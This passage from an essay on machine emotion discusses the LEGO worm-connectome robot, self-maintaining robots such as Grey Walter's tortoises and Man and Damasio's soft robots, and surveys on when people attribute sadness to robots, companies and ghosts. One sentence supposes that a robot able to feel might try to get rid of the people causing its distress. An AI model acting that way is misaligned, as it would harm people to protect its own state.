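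Elektor Magazine's *A Worm Brain Powering a LEGO Robot* describes how the robot's sensors send data to simulated sensory neurons. When the data reach a certain value, these neurons signal the motor neurons, which set the speed and direction of the wheels. According to Smithsonian Magazine, touching the robot's front or back sensors made it move as a worm would, stimulating its nose stopped it, and stimulating its food sensor made it go forward. A video showed it stopping and backing up.

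Other reports went much further. Gizmodo ran the headline *This 302 neuron Lego robot might be alive*. Engadget's *Lego car becomes an avatar for a worm* (2014) said that the robot came when Busbice whistled and backed away from obstacles, "even though it was programmed to do none of those things". Engadget also said that the robot used the worm's genome, but the robot actually used the map of connections between the worm's neurons.

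The robot's builders had to decide that the sonar would stand for the worm's nose and sound would stand for food, and how the signals for 95 muscles would drive two wheels. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the program also simplified the thresholds at which neurons fire. These choices could account for much of what the robot did, even though nobody had to write a rule telling it to reverse when it met a wall.

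A first-person account in O'Reilly Media's *BioCoder #5* (2014) asks whether a brain's wiring gives rise to behaviour and concludes from the robot that the answer is "a resounding yes, at least for simpler animals". The robot's stopping and reversing are weak evidence for this, because Paranoid also backs away from shadows with only one sensor. A better test would be to shuffle the connections between neurons at random, leave the sensors and wheels attached to the same neurons, and see whether the robot still behaved like a worm. If it did, the worm's wiring would not explain the behaviour. OpenWorm's later *C. elegans robot* uses a simplified version of the wiring map, so it can't show how much the full map contributes.

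The worm robot is the closest real machine to the functional copy. It copies which neurons connect to which in a worm's nervous system, though not the details of how each neuron works. It leaves out almost all of the worm's body. Wei quotes a description of it as a machine that "does not eat, defecate, reproduce or die". Food keeps a worm alive, but the whistle that made the robot move forward did nothing for its battery. Even if Busbice had copied the wiring perfectly, nothing the robot detected as food would have been good for it, and losing that "food" would not have harmed it.

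### Machines with something to look after

A much older robot did recharge itself. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small three-wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol. Moderate light attracted them and very bright light repelled them. Their hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp, so a fully charged tortoise stayed out. As its battery ran down, the amplifier for its light sensor weakened, so the lamp attracted it as a moderate light would, and it drove in and recharged.

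Dawson and colleagues include a Lego tortoise in their book, but its program has layers only for moving, steering, sensing light and avoiding obstacles. It wanders like Walter's original tortoise but does not seek to recharge when its battery runs low. Walter's tortoise did, which makes it a simple example of a self-maintaining body, though it could not recognise a loss.

Later robots learned what was good and bad for them. Lim and Yalçin describe how Breazeal's group talked to a robot called Leonardo as one talks to a baby, to teach it that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good. Lim also worked with Hiroshi Okuno on a robot that had its own physical states and an artificial insula. It learned from people who praised, scolded and comforted it. Leonardo's attachment to Big Bird is closer to what sadness requires than a concern for a battery, because it is about a particular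 thing. But associating a toy with something good isn't the same as missing it when it is gone.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made a more ambitious proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They pointed out that robots usually pursue their designers' goals, and asked what would allow a machine to care about what it does. They proposed giving it a body that it has to keep within safe limits, as living things do. Engineers normally try to make robots tough, but Man and Damasio suggested soft materials full of sensors, because a soft body is easy to damage and can register the damage in detail.

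Suppose a soft robotic hand closes around a thorny branch. Its sensors register the pressure of the thorns and then a puncture, and the leak weakens its grip. If the robot can learn to connect the look and feel of the branch with the damage to its body, the branch becomes bad *for the robot*, and not just an object that its designers labelled "avoid". Man and Damasio thought that machines like this could have an equivalent of feeling.

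By 2026 engineers had built parts of this machine separately. In 2022 Hedan Bai, Robert Shepherd and colleagues at Cornell University described a soft four-legged robot that could change how it walked when it was damaged. Its sensors detected the damage and healed after being cut. That year Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven published *Need is all you need*, about a neural network that identifies pictures of digits and clothes. The network is software and has no body. Its classifications can raise or lower its own learning rate, so its mistakes can make it worse at learning. It adapted better than ordinary networks when the meanings of the labels kept changing.

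*Robot Metabolism*, published by a team at Columbia University in 2025, describes robots made of magnetic bars that can attach more bars to themselves and shed broken ones. One pyramid-shaped robot used an extra bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. These robots look more like construction toys than soft animals. They come closer to Seth's idea of a machine that rebuilds itself, although they don't make their own parts. To be sad, a robot like this would also have to notice that a part was missing and be worse off in a way that mattered to it.

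### Is a battery level a stake or just a number?

A robot that must keep its battery charged seems to have something at stake, which is why some people think robots are better candidates for emotion than language models. A sceptic can say that the robot's controller receives only a number. If an engineer makes the battery gauge read 5% when the battery is full, the robot will still go to its charger. The same number would produce the same behaviour in a simulation with no battery. Running out of charge also does the robot little harm, because someone can plug it in a year later and it will work as before.

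The false gauge proves less than it seems to, because a gauge can be wrong only if there is a real condition it is supposed to track. A robot whose gauge is stuck at 100% will still stop when its battery runs out. People can also be wrong about their own bodies, and someone who takes a drug that removes her appetite still needs to eat. Walter's tortoise didn't need a gauge, because its weakening battery changed the circuit directly.

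The sceptic's second point, that an empty battery is more like fainting than dying, is better. A machine that always recovers completely has much less to lose than an animal does. But this is an argument against relying on batteries, not against robots in general. An overheated motor may burn out for good, and a torn soft body may never work properly again. Man and Damasio's proposal is an improvement because it gives the robot a body that it can permanently damage.

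The robot's condition is real, and keeping it within limits can be a matter of survival, but this doesn't show that the robot minds. An ordinary fridge also regulates its temperature and can burn out its compressor, and nobody thinks it cares about either. The best sign that a robot's condition matters to it would be that the condition shapes what it learns, avoids and gives up, as happens in a small way in Man, Damasio and Neven's network. People who think feeling requires more than this would need to say what else is missing. Lim and Yalçin take the possibility that robots could feel seriously enough to ask whether anyone should build such robots, because a robot that could really feel sorry for someone might also be able to suffer. It might even try to get rid of the people causing its distress.

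Whether the robot's losses are permanent may matter more for sadness than whether its own damage is, since the child's survival never depended on her friend. If engineers could restore the robot's companion from a backup, the companion's disappearance would be more like a friend going on holiday than dying.

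## When do people say that a machine is sad?

The people who comforted Feelix may have thought the robot really was sad, or they may have recognised a sad face and played along, as people do with puppets. Only in the first case would they be attributing sadness to it. To find out what people believe, researchers usually describe a machine, a company or an imaginary creature in a few sentences and ask whether it could be in a particular mental state. Few of these surveys include sadness. Most cover pain, anger, regret or happiness, and people don't always treat these alike.

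### Minds that feel and minds that plan

The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published an influential survey in 2007. According to Reuter, more than 1,200 people compared pairs of characters and answered questions such as whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. The characters included people of different ages, a dead person, several animals, a robot and God.

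Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities that went together. If people thought a character could feel hunger and fear, they usually thought it could feel pain and pleasure too. The researchers called this group *experience*. Thought, memory and planning belonged to a second group, *agency*. Together, the two groups accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings.

People sometimes attribute thought to a character without attributing feeling to it. In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe explains that people credited God with thought, memory and planning but not with pleasure, pain or fear. Researchers later found the same pattern when they asked about Google. People would probably respond similarly to the calculating machine, readily crediting it with planning but seldom with sadness.

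But the number of groups seems to depend on how researchers ask. In the 2007 survey, each participant judged a single capacity across many characters. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant judge one character, such as a beetle or a robot, on many capacities. They found three groups: bodily states such as hunger, pain and fear, social feelings such as pride and embarrassment, and abilities such as seeing, remembering and choosing. Sadness about a friend could plausibly belong with either the bodily states or the social feelings, so people who deny that a robot feels pain might still say that it misses someone.

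### Can a company feel regret?

In 2008 Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. They concluded that people think a company can regret something but can't feel regret. If they are right, ordinary people are willing to attribute an emotion to something without thinking it feels that emotion.

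However, only the first sentence says what the regret is about. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, moved this detail to the other sentence and tested both versions on 51 students. In the table, the first and last columns show Knobe and Prinz's scores, and the middle two show Sytsma and Machery's.

| Emotion | Reason, no "feeling" | Reason and "feeling" | Neither | "Feeling", no reason |
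|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 6.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Upset | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

When the reason was moved, the sentences with "feeling" scored slightly higher than those without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a complete sentence. Different people rated the columns, and Sytsma and Machery's students also gave lower scores to most of the other sentences about Acme, so the differences across the rows don't establish that the reason and the word "feeling" both matter.

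Adam Arico avoided this problem in 2010 by testing all four combinations in one study, with sentences about McDonald's and a man called Donald. According to Reuter, adding "about the court's ruling" made a substantial difference, but adding "feeling" made none. So Knobe and Prinz's contrast between having regret and feeling it probably came from how they worded their sentences.

It is also unclear whether people who say that a company is upset mean the company itself. Phelan, Arico and Nichols asked people to replace a group's name with a pronoun, and participants were more likely to choose a plural one if the sentence attributed a mental state to the group. They may have been thinking of the employees. People who say that a Lego person is sad could not mean that the bricks are sad, because the bricks have no feelings of their own.

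### The right body or the right function?

Knobe and Prinz thought that companies seem incapable of feeling because of what they are made of. According to this *body explanation*, people attribute feelings only to things with the right kind of body, usually a living one, no matter how those things behave. According to the rival *function explanation*, people attribute feelings to anything that seems to have the right causes and effects, and treat its body only as a clue to these.

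Acme is a poor test because it differs from a person in both respects. Sytsma and Machery point out that a company can't smile, laugh "or even wag its tail". Their students rated "Acme Corporation has insomnia" 2.0 and "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" 1.9. If people think of depression partly as lying awake at night, both explanations predict that they will find the sentence about depression odd.

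Knobe and Prinz had already replied that a company could have a state with the function of depression. When money ran low, one department would warn the others, which would stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. This is much like the robot's low mood at the ramp. Sytsma and Machery put the example into a stockbroker's speech and asked 48 students about his conclusion. "Acme Corporation is depressed" scored 4.1, and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" scored 4.0.

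Sytsma and Machery thought the students were unsure whether to accept the stockbroker's unusual definition of depression. They may be right, but 4.1 is still much higher than the 1.9 that a similar sentence received without the speech. The questions weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it somewhat supports the function explanation.

Knobe and Prinz also asked directly about sadness. In their story, a sorceress gives a chair a mind, and it thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people don't carry them out properly. The average answer to "Can the enchanted chair feel happy or sad?" was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair isn't alive, so this result is hard to explain if people attribute sadness only to living bodies. Knobe and Prinz suggested that people might instead object to attributing feelings to things made up of other agents, such as companies. Sytsma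 and Machery's explanation was that the chair behaves like an individual and people can imagine it acting happy or sad. On either explanation, people could attribute sadness to a Lego person. But participants were told that the chair had a mind, and people may accept things in a fairy tale that they would reject in a laboratory report.

The philosophers Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan tested the function explanation on a creature without a body. Phelan reports in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that people were as willing to attribute happiness and anger to a ghost as to a living man, if the ghost's states had the right causes and effects. This is strong evidence against the claim that people attribute emotions only to things with bodies. A defender of the body explanation might reply that people imagine ghosts as still having a sort of body, or remember that ghosts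 once had one.

However, God has no body either, and people deny that God feels fear. The function explanation can account for this too. Fear protects people from harm, but nothing can harm an all-powerful being, so its fear would serve no function.

In *Attribution functionalism*, Phelan (2026) uses two further studies to argue that the main experiments supporting the body explanation share a flaw. When researchers add a body to a description, they also suggest more things the creature could do. For example, a robot with a face and hands seems able to wince or hold on to someone, whereas a metal box doesn't. Phelan concludes that little compelling evidence remains against even an extreme version of the function explanation.

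### Jimmy and the red box

Robots make a better comparison with people than companies do, because they are individuals. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery's 2010 study used a robot called Jimmy, which Sytsma describes in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* as a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one story, Jimmy picked out a box of the right colour and put it in front of a door. When people without training in philosophy were asked whether Jimmy saw red, their average answer was 5.15 on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). In another story, Jimmy avoided something that would hurt a person, and the average answer to whether Jimmy felt pain was 2.54. People also tended to deny that Jimmy felt anger.

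Philosophers usually count seeing red and feeling pain as equally clear examples of phenomenal consciousness, so participants with a background in philosophy were more doubtful that Jimmy saw red, rating it 3.48. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't group mental states by whether there is something it is like to be in them.

Other researchers objected that "seeing red" can just mean distinguishing red things from things of other colours, which a camera and a program can do. Fiala, Arico and Nichols gave people a list of statements about the robot Jimmy to choose from, including "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". Only 7 of 25 people said the robot saw green, but just 16 of 28 said so of a normal student called Timmy, so something was wrong with the list. When Sytsma repeated the test with 90 people, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. After he changed the wording to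 "saw the blue box", slightly more than half agreed. In another study, asking whether Jimmy *experienced* red did not significantly change the average answer. People seem willing to say that robots see, but how many say so depends heavily on the options they are given.

The denial of pain and anger matters more for sadness. Fiala and colleagues call it "effectively a platitude in our culture that robots are incapable of pain or emotion". They propose that people judge minds through two processes. The first is fast and automatic. It responds to eyes, faces and certain kinds of movement, and inclines us to attribute all sorts of mental states. The second is slower and can overrule the first using our beliefs about robots. This would explain how someone could say "poor you" to Feelix and then write on a questionnaire that robots have no feelings.

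Appearance may also affect how people feel about the robot. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray, 2012) proposes that humanlike robots are unnerving because their looks lead people to think they can feel, not because they seem able to act and plan. If so, people who want to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion may have a reason to deny that such a robot is sad.

### A human brain in a robot's body

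Bryce Huebner tried to separate the effects of the brain from those of the rest of the body. He described four characters: an ordinary human, a human with a computer for a brain, a robot with a human brain, and a robot with a computer for a brain. People were about equally willing to say that each had beliefs.

People answered differently about pain. They clearly agreed that the ordinary human felt it, but they were divided when either the brain or the body was artificial. Of the 25 people who read about the human with a computer brain, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 chose neither. For the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 chose neither.

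Huebner also asked about emotion, with sentences such as "It feels happy when it gets what it wants". On these, the human with a computer brain scored significantly lower than the ordinary human, but the robot with a human brain did not. Knobe wrote in Scientific American that a humanlike body made people more likely to attribute consciousness even when the researchers took the type of brain into account. In Huebner's direct comparisons between characters with human brains, a humanlike body made people more likely to attribute pain, but not emotion.

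Fewer than 30 people read about each character, so Huebner could easily have missed a real effect of the body on emotion. Still, the results suggest that people might readily attribute sadness to a Lego body with a human brain, and be much more doubtful about a human body with a Lego brain. Supporters of the body explanation can say that the brain is the living part that matters, while supporters of the function explanation can say that people don't expect a computer to do everything a brain does. Neither side can rule out the other's explanation unless participants believe that the computer would do everything a brain does.

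### The robot newborn

McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, took more care to match the behaviour. In their story, a company called Kymoto makes robot babies so that teenagers can practise looking after a newborn. One of them, Jane-R, looks like the identical twin of Jane, a normal two-week-old baby. Jane-R sucks when a nipple touches her mouth and cries when someone pinches her, and people who look after both babies for a day can't tell which is which. But she is made of steel and silicon, with chips in place of neurons. The company also makes robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps.

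Participants read that a bee had stung both Jane-R and Jane, and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that each felt pain. They also answered questions about an itch when a fly landed on the nose, warmth in the sun, and pressure when someone pressed an arm. McLaughlin and Rose asked the same kinds of questions about the other three pairs. They recruited 100 people and kept the 81 who answered all the questions about the story correctly.

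These people attributed sensations to the living creatures much more readily than to the robots. They even attributed sensations more readily to the real Venus flytrap, a plant, than to the robot newborn. In a second study, 170 people also took a short reasoning test that rewards those who check their first answer. Those who passed were generally even less willing to say that the robots felt anything, so people's doubts about robots don't seem to come from failing to think.

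The flytrap is the best evidence here for the body explanation, because it does very little that a person in pain does, while the robot newborn does nearly all of it. But the story may have exaggerated the difference. Participants judged each robot alongside its living counterpart, after reading at length about what the robot was made of. They also knew that a company had designed the robot newborn to cry like a baby, so they could discount its cries as Block discounted the nation of China's winces.

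McLaughlin and Rose argued against the view that the right behaviour is enough for feeling, and their results show that most people reject it. But function theories can reject it too, because they also require the right internal causes. McLaughlin and Rose considered asking about a robot whose internal organisation matched a person's, which would have been close to the functional copy. They postponed this because the idea would be hard to explain in a questionnaire for people who had never studied the mind.

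Surveys about perfect copies made of the usual materials suggest how people might judge a person built from Lego. Sytsma and Snater asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of their body, including the brain. Agreement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured averaged only 4.25 on a seven-point scale. In another study, people read about a hamster and a duplicate that was "100% identical". On average, they rated mental attributes, such as being afraid of a laboratory intern, 1.15 points lower for the duplicate than for the original, though still above the middle of the scale.

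Neither explanation predicts people's hesitation about the duplicates, because the duplicates have the right kind of body and should also have the right function. Some people may believe in a soul that scientists can't copy, and others may doubt that the copying would work. Sytsma and Snater didn't ask whether the duplicate would share the original's physical features, so we can't tell how many people doubted the copying. So if people refused to call a Lego copy sad, we couldn't assume that the plastic was the reason.

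### What people look for in an emotion

In these surveys, researchers change the creature and keep the mental state fixed. In 2022 Rodrigo Díaz instead used stories about people and varied three parts of the emotion: whether the character appraised an event in a certain way, underwent bodily changes, or felt an urge to act. Participants rated how far the emotion was present. Díaz found that none of the three parts was necessary or sufficient for attributing an emotion.

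Díaz's participants agreed with neither James, who would have expected people to withdraw the word "grief" once the bodily change had gone, nor Nussbaum, who would have expected the judgement of loss to be enough. They seem to apply emotion words as people apply "bird", confidently to robins and less confidently to penguins. However, how much the bodily changes and urges mattered depended on the appraisal, which suggests that people see the parts as connected. A lump in the throat may count towards sadness when someone has lost a friend but count for little when she has swallowed a large pill.

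If people judge machines in the same way, the lack of a heartbeat shouldn't by itself stop them from calling a Lego robot sad. The robot at the ramp might seem sadder to them if they knew its companion had gone. This would fit Arico's finding that giving a reason makes it sound more natural to say that a company is upset. Díaz and Reuter also argue that whether people call someone sad depends partly on whether the emotion fits the situation. Researchers could easily test this by showing two groups videos of the same robot slowing down and telling only one group that it had lost its companion.

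In a separate study of how people use emotion words, Díaz and Reuter found that people distinguish between *being* sad and *feeling* sad. So survey respondents may answer "Is the robot sad?" differently from "Does the robot feel sad?"

### Giving electric shocks to a Lego robot

How people treat a machine might reveal what they think it feels. In 2005 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving a man increasingly strong electric shocks. Bartneck's team replaced the man with a Lego robot. Every participant went up to the highest voltage, whereas 40% did in the version of Milgram's experiment that the team used for comparison.

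This suggests that the participants worried less about hurting a robot than about hurting a man. It doesn't show that they thought the robot felt nothing, because many of Milgram's participants also continued to the end, even though they had good reason to think the man was in pain.

Strong attachment to a machine doesn't show that a person believes it has feelings. McLaughlin and Rose mention soldiers who became so attached to bomb-detecting robots that they risked their lives to save them. The soldiers may have believed that the robots could suffer, but people also run into burning houses for photographs and cry over film characters they don't believe exist.

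Someone can also recognise a worried expression on a Lego minifigure without thinking that anything is worrying it. Bartneck and other colleagues later had people rate the emotions on more than 600 different minifigure faces. The faces fell into six groups, for disdain, confidence, concern, fear, happiness and anger, with no separate group for sadness.

Chatbots have no face or body, but they can talk about feelings at length. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported a survey of 300 people in the United States, about two-thirds of whom thought that ChatGPT had at least some degree of subjective experience. That figure includes people who gave very low ratings, but it is still surprising if people think that subjective experience requires a living body. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give it higher ratings. Conversation may persuade people in a way that a short description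 of a box-moving robot can't.

### Can a survey show whether a machine is sad?

Widely shared attributions can be badly wrong. McLaughlin and Rose recount that in 1457 a court tried a sow and her piglets for killing a child. It convicted the sow but acquitted the piglets because they were too young to make informed choices. Courts also convicted locusts of eating crops. Agreement among survey participants is no better evidence of what a machine feels, since they know only what the researchers have told them about it.

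Surveys are better evidence of what people mean by "sad" than of whether a machine is sad. According to analytic functionalism, which Lewis defended, the ordinary meanings of words like "pain" define mental states by their causes and effects. This is a claim about how people use language, so surveys can test it. If it were true of "sad", someone who accepted that the functional copy's states had all the right causes and effects could not deny that it was sad without changing what the word means. Surveys still couldn't establish that any particular machine had such states, just as we need a blood test, rather than a survey of what people mean by "diabetic", to find out who has diabetes.

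The results about the ghost don't quite show that analytic functionalism is true. Eric Thomson, a reader of Phelan's post, objected that people may use causes and effects as evidence of pain without thinking that pain consists of them, just as we infer fire from smoke without thinking that fire is smoke. Phelan replied that people tacitly think of an experience of pain as a state that represents damage to the body. But participants could give the same answers about the ghost whether they thought its behaviour constituted its anger or was merely a sign of it.

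McLaughlin and Rose think that a good theory of consciousness has to fit people's considered judgements as well as the physical facts, and they expect such a theory to confirm that materials matter. But their participants were more willing to attribute sensations to a Venus flytrap than to the robot newborn, and McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think that the plant feels anything. If they can set aside people's judgements about the plant, a functionalist can do the same for the robot. Both sides would need an argument that doesn't depend on the survey.
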